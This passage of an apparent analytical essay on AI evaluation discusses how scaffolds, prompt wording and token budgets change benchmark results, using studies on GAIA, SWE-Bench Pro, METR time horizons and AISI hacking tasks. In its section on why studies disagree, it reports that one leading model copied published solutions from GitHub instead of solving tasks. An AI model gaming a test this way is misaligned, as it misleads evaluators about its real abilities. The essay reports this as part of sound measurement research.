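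Benk and Sokol therefore want researchers to assess how people decide, at three levels. The lowest level is the choice between options, such as left or right. The middle level is the choice of method, which might be a rule, a small reversible step, advice from an experienced hiker or delegation to an AI. The highest level concerns what the person wants and which options and criteria belong in the decision. Accepting an AI's recommendation is only one method, and an AI could also help at the other levels, for instance by asking whether the hiker cares more about speed or shelter. On their account, a decision is good if its structure reflects the person's goals and its method suits the problem.

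The hiker example is weaker than it looks, because decision theory can account for the injury once someone has thought of it. Suppose the left path takes two hours with a 5% chance of injury, the right path takes three hours with a 1% chance, and the hiker considers an injury as bad as losing 100 hours. The expected loss is 7 hours on the left and 4 on the right, so the hiker should go right. The tool's mistake was to compare the paths only by length. The hiker could not have learned from decision theory that injuries should be considered, and Benk and Sokol are right that measuring trust in the tool would not have revealed this either.

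Benk and Sokol's argument also largely doesn't address the problem of untested set-ups. They distinguish large-world uncertainty from *ambiguity*, in which the probabilities are unknown but discoverable. A company that doesn't know how often a model will process its invoices correctly in new software faces ambiguity, and can resolve it with a trial. Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is useful for well-defined problems like this one, but object to using it as a general standard for decisions made with AI.

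### Where the two forms conflict

Benk and Sokol say that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only once the decision problem is settled. Both groups reject judging a decision by its actual outcome, but they disagree about what to judge it by instead. Guo and colleagues need a fixed set of payoffs before they can say that someone overrelied, while Benk and Sokol think that fixing the payoffs may remove the hardest part of the decision.

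Hullman and colleagues anticipate such criticism, arguing that researchers who reject the Bayesian standard should justify another one just as rigorously. They say that without a well-defined problem, researchers can describe what people do but cannot conclude that those people decided badly. Benk and Sokol object that this excludes the situations of most interest. Hullman and colleagues have the better argument about claims of overtrust, because judging that someone expected too much requires a standard for how much they should have expected. Benk and Sokol have not yet offered a way to measure whether a decision's structure reflects a person's goals. But a lack of measurements doesn't show that people are using AI well on open-ended problems.

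One possible compromise is to use rules of thumb to build small-world models of a problem and then apply decision theory inside each model. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) discusses reasoners that work this way. The hiker could first decide, perhaps with an AI's help, that time and safety both matter, and then compare the paths as above.

This works less well when the person's goals change along the way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two jobs to take and says that salary matters most. The chatbot correctly recommends the better-paid job. After another week of conversation, the person decides that free time matters more and now prefers the other job. They should accept the recommendation under the original payoffs but reject it under the new ones. The framework of Guo and colleagues gives a clear answer for each set of payoffs but no way to choose between the two sets. Benk and Sokol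 would ask whether the conversation helped the person work out what they wanted or talked them into something. That is a better question, but someone deciding whether to have such a conversation would still want to know how often the model helps and how often it misleads, and these success rates, like any others, may differ from one set-up to another.

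## Does changing the scaffold or the prompt change the profile?

How much the four views differ in practice depends on how a new set-up affects models' scores. It could shift every score by the same amount, help some models more than others and so change their ranking, or change which tasks get solved, even if no model's average moves. The table shows each outcome for two invented models, A and B, when the scaffold changes.

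| Scaffold | A on coding | A on research | B on coding | B on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| New: every score shifts equally | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| New: models change places | 60% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| New: different tasks get solved | 40% | 60% | 30% | 50% |

An equal shift is compatible with a fixed profile, because the same correction fits every entry. When models change places, a correction based on A is wrong for B, and when different tasks get solved, a correction based on coding is wrong for research. The change in the last row is the easiest to miss because A still averages 50% and B 40%, so a leaderboard that lists only averages would not show it.

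### Starace's experiment on GAIA

The GAIA benchmark tests general-purpose AI assistants on questions that require them to browse the web, read files and combine what they find. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from largest to smallest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting data. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

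In *ReAct*, the simplest scaffold, the model takes an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next. In *planner-actor-rater*, the model acts as a planner, an actor that carries out the plan with tools, and a rater that judges the answer and can request more work. In *planner-then-executor*, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt. The table gives success rates on the 86 harder questions, excluding runs cut short by a software fault.

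| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |

Opus did 28 points better with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct when faulty runs are left out, but only 14 points better when they count as failures. Across the whole experiment, 314 runs ended after Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an unexpected error code, all of them with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting these runs as failures understates how well the planning scaffolds performed, since the fault was in the provider's software. Leaving them out may overstate it, because long searches were more likely to hit the error and hard questions tend to need long searches. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

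Each scaffold has a different leader, although the differences between the top models in the planning scaffolds are mostly small enough to be due to chance. If the faulty runs count as failures, GPT-5.5 also leads with planner-actor-rater. But with ReAct, Opus is about 20 points behind GPT-5.5, and someone who had tested the models only with ReAct would have ruled Opus out. Sonnet comes fourth and Haiku fifth with every scaffold.

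ReAct also came with a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so Opus's gain may be due as much to the tools as to the planning. The planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how each one organises the work. The next table shows how many points higher each model scored with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor on the harder questions.

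| Model | Faulty runs count as failures | Faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +20 | +26 |
| Opus 4.7 | +4 | +1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +2 | +3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −4 | −4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11 | −11 |

Only the differences for Haiku and Gemini are too large to plausibly be due to chance. With the same questions and tools, the scaffold that was better for Haiku was worse for Gemini, so no single correction for the scaffold would work for both.

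Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, then rejected the prediction because Opus had the largest gap. That conclusion depends on the ReAct results. Between the two scaffolds with shared tools, Opus was among the least sensitive models and Haiku was the most sensitive. The experiment therefore does not settle whether scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

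Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to control costs, although the original plan was to have it on. A model that can reason before it acts may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could differ with reasoning on.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether scaffolds change which kinds of task models solve. Starace expected planner-then-executor to help most on questions with attached documents, but found no reliable sign of this. There were only 16 such questions. Haiku failed most of them with planner-then-executor, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct, so planning could not have raised their scores on those.

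### How much of a ranking survives a change of scaffold

Starace's five models are too few to estimate how stable rankings are in general. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, where each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model.

Their method, *generalizability theory*, comes from educational testing. When several examiners mark several essays by each pupil, the marks vary because pupils differ, because some essay topics are harder, because some examiners are stricter, and because some examiners happen to like some pupils' style. The method estimates how much each source contributes. In this case the models are the pupils, the tasks are the essay topics and the scaffolds are the examiners. Hardy and colleagues divide the variation into these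 parts:

- *V<sub>M</sub>*: lasting differences between models
- *V<sub>S</sub>*: differences between scaffolds that affect every model alike
- *V<sub>MS</sub>*: particular models suiting particular scaffolds
- *V<sub>MT</sub>*: particular models suiting particular tasks
- *V<sub>ST</sub>*: particular scaffolds suiting particular tasks
- *V<sub>E</sub>*: everything else, including chance

Each is a variance on the scale of log-odds, the same scale as ability and difficulty in item response theory. If evaluators test every model on *t* tasks in *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the resulting ranking of models is:

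*model reliability = V<sub>M</sub> / (V<sub>M</sub> + V<sub>MT</sub>/t + V<sub>MS</sub>/s + V<sub>E</sub>/(t × s))*

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between observed scores and the scores evaluators would get by averaging over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. The formula omits *V<sub>S</sub>* because shifting all scores equally does not change their ranking.

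Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain *t*. Suppose *V<sub>M</sub>* and *V<sub>MS</sub>* are both 0.5 and there are two scaffolds. Then *V<sub>MS</sub>*/2 stays at 0.25 however many tasks are added, so reliability cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. The table also assumes plausible values for the other terms, 1 for *V<sub>MT</sub>* and 3.3 for *V<sub>E</sub>*.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Model reliability |
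|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.87 |

Multiplying the number of tasks by ten adds 0.04, while multiplying the number of scaffolds by five adds 0.25. Someone choosing a finished product has a different question, which is how well the benchmark ranks complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold. Differences due to scaffolds and pairings then count as real differences:

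*system reliability = (V<sub>M</sub> + V<sub>S</sub> + V<sub>MS</sub>) / (V<sub>M</sub> + V<sub>S</sub> + V<sub>MS</sub> + (V<sub>MT</sub> + V<sub>ST</sub> + V<sub>E</sub>)/t)*

If *V<sub>S</sub>* is 0.5 and *V<sub>ST</sub>* is 1, system reliability with 50 tasks is 0.93. The same results would then rank systems very well but the models inside them only moderately well.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern on all nine benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise model reliability by at most 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. The high reliability for systems fits Ndzomga's finding that rankings were stable across eight benchmarks, since those rankings were also of complete agents.

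Scaffolds also affected which tasks got solved. Hardy and colleagues put the probability that *V<sub>ST</sub>* is larger than *V<sub>MT</sub>* at 84%. If that is right, changing the scaffold alters the pattern of solved and unsolved tasks more than changing the model does. A profile could still be corrected for the scaffold if the scaffold favoured the same tasks for every model, but each kind of task would need a separate correction. Hardy and colleagues could not tell how often a scaffold helps one model on one task and another model on a different task. Most combinations of model, scaffold and task had a single run, so *V<sub>E</sub>* combines these effects with chance.

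The same analysis offers some support for a latent trait. When Hardy and colleagues combined all nine benchmarks, lasting differences between models had a variance of about 0.61. The effects of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold had a variance of about 0.13 when they held across benchmarks and 0.30 when they were specific to one benchmark. Testing on many benchmarks averages out the benchmark-specific effects, and it raised projected model reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same number of tasks. The combined estimates also matched the order of models on four outside benchmarks better than simple average scores did, though three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models. So models seem to differ in a general way that carries over between scaffolds, but a single benchmark with two scaffolds measures it poorly.

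The estimates for single benchmarks are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how closely the rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree. On Online Mind2Web the figure was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability is also low when the models are about equally good, because *V<sub>M</sub>* is then small.

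In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues study the same leaderboard more directly, so their results are not independent evidence. They separate "rising tide" changes, which help nearly every model, from "turbulent" ones, which help some and hurt others, and find about as many of each. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, two models kept the same order after a switch of scaffold only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

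### Two comparisons in which the scaffold hardly mattered

SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark on which Opus 4.5's score varied by nearly ten points between scaffolds, turned out to contain many faulty tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, with one attempt per task. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

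| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Pairings of model and scaffold explained another 0.4%. The scaffold did change token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million with Pi.

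The model's share is also small, so these percentages alone don't show that rankings are stable across scaffolds. That depends on the ratio of the model's share to the share for pairings, which is about seven to one. Putting the two shares into the reliability formula gives a ceiling of about 0.96 with three scaffolds, compared with 0.67 in the invented example. The comparison is rough, because Dan and colleagues measured variation in raw successes instead of log-odds and tested only three models. The high figure also depends on Inkling, which came last in every scaffold. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 changed places under Pi, though by less than a point.

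The study doesn't rule out that changing the scaffold changed which tasks a model solved. The remaining 65% of the variation was between runs, and one run per combination isn't enough to separate chance from a scaffold's effect on particular tasks. GLM-5.3's scores with mini-swe-agent and Pi differed by less than a point, but it solved 15 tasks only with mini-swe-agent and 21 only with Pi. It would probably have had different results on some of those 36 tasks if it had run twice in the same scaffold.

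METR reached a similar result in February 2026. It measures time horizons mainly with its own general-purpose scaffolds, and critics suspected that models would do much better in developers' coding products. METR therefore tested Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model suggest and rate several possible actions before one is carried out.

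To allow for chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than a coin toss, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

METR's result shows that the developers' scaffolds had no overwhelming advantage on these tasks, but time horizons are so imprecise that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one. METR also compared each product with the scaffold that had seemed to suit its model best in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. If those tests are right, a scaffold can help one model more than another. Codex and Claude Code may also have been at a disadvantage because they were designed for use with a person present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs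 by offering further help, although no user was there.

### Why the studies disagree

Faulty benchmarks can make scaffolds look more important than they are. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those once they blocked access. The other 114 account for almost 16 points, so a scaffold with web access could score much higher than one without it for reasons unrelated to coding skill. Faults can also hide differences, as the web-fetching error did for Opus on GAIA's harder questions. But they don't explain why Gemini scored 11 points higher in one planning scaffold than in the other, since all of Gemini's runs finished and the questions and tools were the same.

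Saturation explains more of the disagreement. When a model already solves 96% of tasks, a better scaffold can add at most 4 percentage points. An improvement that would raise a 50% success rate to 73% would raise a 96% rate only to about 98.5%.

Dan and colleagues also reported scores on the 51 hardest tasks, which allows a direct check. The table compares OpenCode with Pi on both sets of tasks. The last column shows how many times higher the odds of success were with OpenCode than with Pi.

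| Model and tasks | Pi | OpenCode | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, all 642 | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points | 2.1 |
| Inkling, hardest 51 | 41% | 63% | 22 points | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3, all 642 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points | 1.8 |
| Kimi K3, hardest 51 | 80% | 88% | 8 points | 1.8 |

Inkling's gap was nearly three times as large on the hard tasks, and Kimi K3's was more than four times as large, but the odds ratios hardly changed. OpenCode also raised Kimi K3's odds of success almost as much as those of Inkling, the supposed exception. The counts are small, since Kimi K3's 8-point gap comes from four tasks. Even so, the scaffold's 0.3% share probably reflects the easy tasks as much as the scaffolds. GLM-5.3 is a better example of real insensitivity to the scaffold, because its scores differed by only one task in 51 even on the hard set.

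The choice of scaffolds also matters, and it is unsurprising that similar ones gave similar scores. Mini-swe-agent, Pi, OpenCode and Codex all let the model work in a simple loop on a computer, as does Claude Code for the most part. Starace's scaffolds differed more, since one stopped the model from looking anything up until it had finished its plan. The leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used mixes general scaffolds with ones built for a particular benchmark.

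The choice of model has a less consistent effect. The weakest model was the most sensitive in both Dan and colleagues' study and Starace's comparison of the planning scaffolds. This suggests that strong models are less affected by a poor scaffold, although Gemini is a counterexample.

Together, the studies suggest that a user can move a strong model between ordinary coding scaffolds without changing their expectations much, as long as the tasks are well within its ability. The user has less reason for confidence if the tasks are hard, the model is small or the new scaffold organises the work very differently. In those cases, one model's results are a poor guide to how much another will gain or lose from the switch.

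### Rewording the prompt

A new prompt may add something useful, such as a strategy or an instruction to take notes, and this can greatly change what a model achieves. Or it may only reword or reformat the same request. A profile that changed with rewording alone would be of little use, since people phrase the same request differently.

Concern about rewording goes back to the 2023 formatting study by Sclar and colleagues. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the study tested open models of the time on prompts with a few worked examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) used the same type of prompt and found that changing only the separator between the examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

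Much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Some evaluators check which of the listed options the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. Others use software that searches the reply for an answer in an exact format. If a new prompt wording leads the model to reply "the second option" instead of "B", the software may mark a correct answer wrong.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. They scored the answers in two ways: by rigid rules, and by asking another language model whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 under the rigid rules ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model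 as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge.

Rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings that different prompts produced, for the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
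| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rewording the prompt still changed the models' order considerably. These were small models, and small changes in score can reorder models that are close together, but individual answers changed as well. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions had the same result with all 12 prompts, compared with 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Hua and colleagues had removed random variation from the models' answers, so the wording must have caused the changes. A likely reason is that when a model is guessing, its guess changes with the wording.

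Stronger models seem to be affected less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked only for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert and work through set steps, and a third required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this high leave little room for variation, but two small models that scored between 56% and 64% showed no significant effect either. On a shorter test of 77 questions, one of these small models had scored from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt. The difference disappeared on the longer test, which suggests some reports of prompt sensitivity are noise from small samples.

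*CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems written from a template and on reworded versions with the same solution. Each model's average accuracy was about the same on both. However, the weaker models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, sometimes solved one version of a problem but not the other. The newest and strongest models did this less often. Part of the inconsistency may be chance, since a model that solves a problem 80% of the time can get it right once and wrong the next time even when the wording is identical.

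Two studies from October 2026 found larger effects, but they used the kinds of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised. In *CaLLM* (2026), two prompt templates gave Google's Gemma 3 almost the same average on one collection of tasks (0.34 and 0.35), but one template was much better for tasks that required writing and the other for tasks that required choosing an answer. However, the score measured how closely the model's words matched a reference answer, so a template could have lowered it merely by making replies longer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) scored models by how they ranked the possible answers, and found that the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

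For strong current models, then, rewording the prompt changes the profile much less than changing the scaffold does. When the scoring is fair, rewording rarely changes average performance on a kind of task by much. Single answers are less stable, especially on questions near the limit of a model's ability. If one user gets a correct answer to a hard question, a colleague who words it differently may get a wrong one.

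### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies tested many models in many scaffolds with repeated runs on tasks of suitable difficulty. An experiment could do so with eight models of varying strength from several developers, eight scaffolds that people actually use, and 150 tasks split equally among coding, research and office work. Experts would check the tasks beforehand, and the experimenters would use pilot runs to select tasks that most models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. At least four of the scaffolds would offer the same tools, to separate the effect of tools from that of planning. Every model would attempt every task four times in every scaffold, with reasoning turned on, and two of the four attempts would use reworded instructions.

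That makes 38,400 runs, which would cost roughly $90,000 to $115,000 at the $2.30 to $3 per task that Dan and colleagues report for leading models. By comparison, Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the leaderboard runs they analysed at more than $47,000.

The researchers would use seven of the scaffolds to estimate each model's ability at each kind of work. They would then run one model on the coding tasks in the eighth scaffold, use those 200 runs to work out how much harder or easier the scaffold made the tasks, and predict how every other model would do there on all three kinds of work. They would repeat this with each scaffold left out in turn.

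If a fixed profile exists and scaffolds only shift it, the predictions should typically be off by about 5 points, which is the error chance alone would produce with 200 runs on each side. If the predictions are accurate for coding but much less accurate for research and office work, and the errors are similar for every model, there is still a fixed profile, but it needs a separate correction for each kind of task. If the errors differ from model to model, as the results for Haiku and Gemini suggest they might, no correction would carry over from one model to another, and a claim about what a model can do would have to name the scaffold.

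## Does performance reach a ceiling as computing budgets grow?

A new scaffold can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. A larger budget need not make it worse at any, because a model that solves a task early can leave the rest of the budget unused. On the elicitation view, the reference point for a task is the model's best success rate in any set-up that counts. Evaluators can find that rate, at least for one scaffold, if success rates level off as the budget grows. If the rates are still rising at the largest budget tried, evaluators have only a lower bound.

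*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI with the security company Irregular in March 2026, explains that many older models soon stopped improving when given more tokens, because they lost track of their work and couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onwards did better. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. The average attempt cost around $10, and all cost less than $60.

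AISI found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. The rise must end by 100%, but it could continue for a long time before then. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, the model would need 13 more doublings to reach 100%, or about 410 billion tokens, which would cost $80,000 or more per attempt. Nobody knows whether the pace would hold that long, and few evaluators could afford to test it.

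### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended the question beyond hacking in their June 2026 paper. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all in the same simple scaffold, which summarised older material when the record grew too long. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On most of the benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any submitted answer was right.

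The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget evaluators usually allow and the largest in the study. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects, FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems, and HealthBench has medical conversations.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
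| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but from a starting budget of 1 million tokens.

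McFadyen and colleagues also drew on earlier results from two hacking tests. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack with 32 steps.

A performance curve counted as having levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points, equivalent to 1 point for a tenfold increase. By this standard, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. All six were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million.

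Some older models seemed to reach a limit on difficult tasks. Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier than their successors on FrontierMath, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before its 100 million tokens ran out. These are the best candidates for a real ceiling, though only for those models in that type of scaffold.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a fixed budget is more likely to run out on them. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, although individual tasks varied widely. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

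Suppose a model can complete any task but needs 2 million tokens for each hour the task would take a person. It would fail every task longer than 75 minutes under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, but only those longer than 25 hours under a cap of 50 million. An evaluator who used the smaller cap would see success on short tasks and failure on long ones, just as if the model lacked the skill for long tasks.

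AISI's results show part of this effect. It estimated the 80% time horizon for hacking tasks, which is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the cap had been the only obstacle and the tokens needed rose in proportion to task length, the twentyfold larger budget should have lengthened the horizon about twentyfold rather than sevenfold, so the models were probably failing for other reasons as well.

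A larger budget also made progress look faster. AISI had estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months when models had 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the smaller budget were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one.

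The trend line became steeper because the extra tokens increased newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of a larger budget on an old model and apply the same correction to a new one.

### Where extra computing adds little

On HealthBench, a computing budget more than 600 times the usual one barely improved performance. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can run its code or try out an exploit, but it can't test medical advice on a patient.

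Results on Humanity's Last Exam offer some support for this explanation. McFadyen and colleagues found that the larger budget added 15.5 points when the scaffold gave models feedback on whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Users who don't know the answer to an expert-level question can't provide that feedback, so they should expect a gain closer to 8.3 points.

Even 8.3 points may be too many, because the score counts an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a working fix tended to keep it.

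Models' ability to check their work does not explain every result. On FrontierMath, the gain from the larger budget was about the same with and without feedback. On the coding benchmarks, where checking is easy, budgets above the usual level added little. Extra tokens also added little for Opus 4.5 in METR's test of Claude Code. A model that can check its code may finish the useful checks within the usual budget.

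The flat curve on HealthBench also does not prove that the models had reached their limit. They may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply. But another scaffold might have helped them, or the small language model that graded the answers might have failed to detect improvements. McFadyen and colleagues consider all three explanations possible.

### One long attempt or many short ones

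An evaluator can spend a budget on one long attempt, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes, or divide it among several short attempts that start afresh. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

With *p* = 0.2, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is 89%. This is the right figure for a hacker who can try ten exploits and see whether any works, or for a programmer with a reliable automatic test. It doesn't apply to a user who can't recognise the right answer, because that user still has to choose one of the ten.

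| How the user chooses among ten answers | Chance of choosing a right one |
|---|---|
| Checks every answer perfectly | 89% |
| Takes the most common answer, when every wrong answer is different | 65% |
| Picks one at random | 20% |
| Takes the most common answer, when every wrong answer is the same | 2% |

Taking a vote among the answers works well if the model's mistakes are scattered, but if the model keeps making the same mistake, voting will nearly always select it. The model solves 89% of such problems within ten attempts but only 20% in one, so someone who read the first figure and then accepted a single answer would overtrust it by 69 percentage points.

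The formula also assumes that every task has the same chance of success, but real tasks differ. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 20%, but in ten attempts at each task it will solve almost all of the first half and none of the rest. That is about 50% of tasks, while the formula predicts 89%.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten that could each use a tenth of it. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any of them succeeded. For HealthBench, which awards partial marks, they counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median.

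| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The result for Humanity's Last Exam confirms that the questions differ greatly in difficulty for these models. If all the questions were equally hard, ten independent short attempts would succeed at least once on 97% of them, even if each attempt had only a 30% chance of success.

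Scores levelled off most clearly on HealthBench, but they also improved the most there when models made separate attempts. The plateau was therefore a limit on what one long attempt could achieve, and the models could produce better answers than it suggested. A patient would benefit only if someone could pick out those better answers.

Splitting the budget across several attempts can also lower performance. On Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, ten attempts overtook one only when the total budget was near its maximum, because each attempt needed many tokens to make progress. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, ten short attempts at FrontierMath did worse than a single long one. The best way to use a given budget depends on the task and the model.

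Unlimited attempts create a deeper problem for the elicitation view, because the formula approaches 100% as *k* grows for any *p* above zero. With a perfect checker and no limit on attempts, a program that typed random characters would eventually produce a correct proof, so its highest success rate would equal the strongest model's. The highest possible rate is therefore not a useful reference point unless evaluators limit the budget and say who does the checking. That limit depends on what the evaluation is for, not on the model's weights.

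### When the test runs out before the model does

A score can also stop rising because the test has no harder tasks left. In one harness, GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 at every effort setting, so we can infer little about Astra's own ceiling from those scores.

METR ran into the same difficulty with its time horizons in 2026. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added this result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other times are estimates.

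A simplified example shows why a shortage of long tasks matters so much. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take people 16 hours, and an evaluator estimates the 50% horizon from those ten results alone, using METR's formula with a slope of 0.7.

| Successes on ten 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 29 hours |
| 7 | 54 hours |
| 8 | 116 hours |

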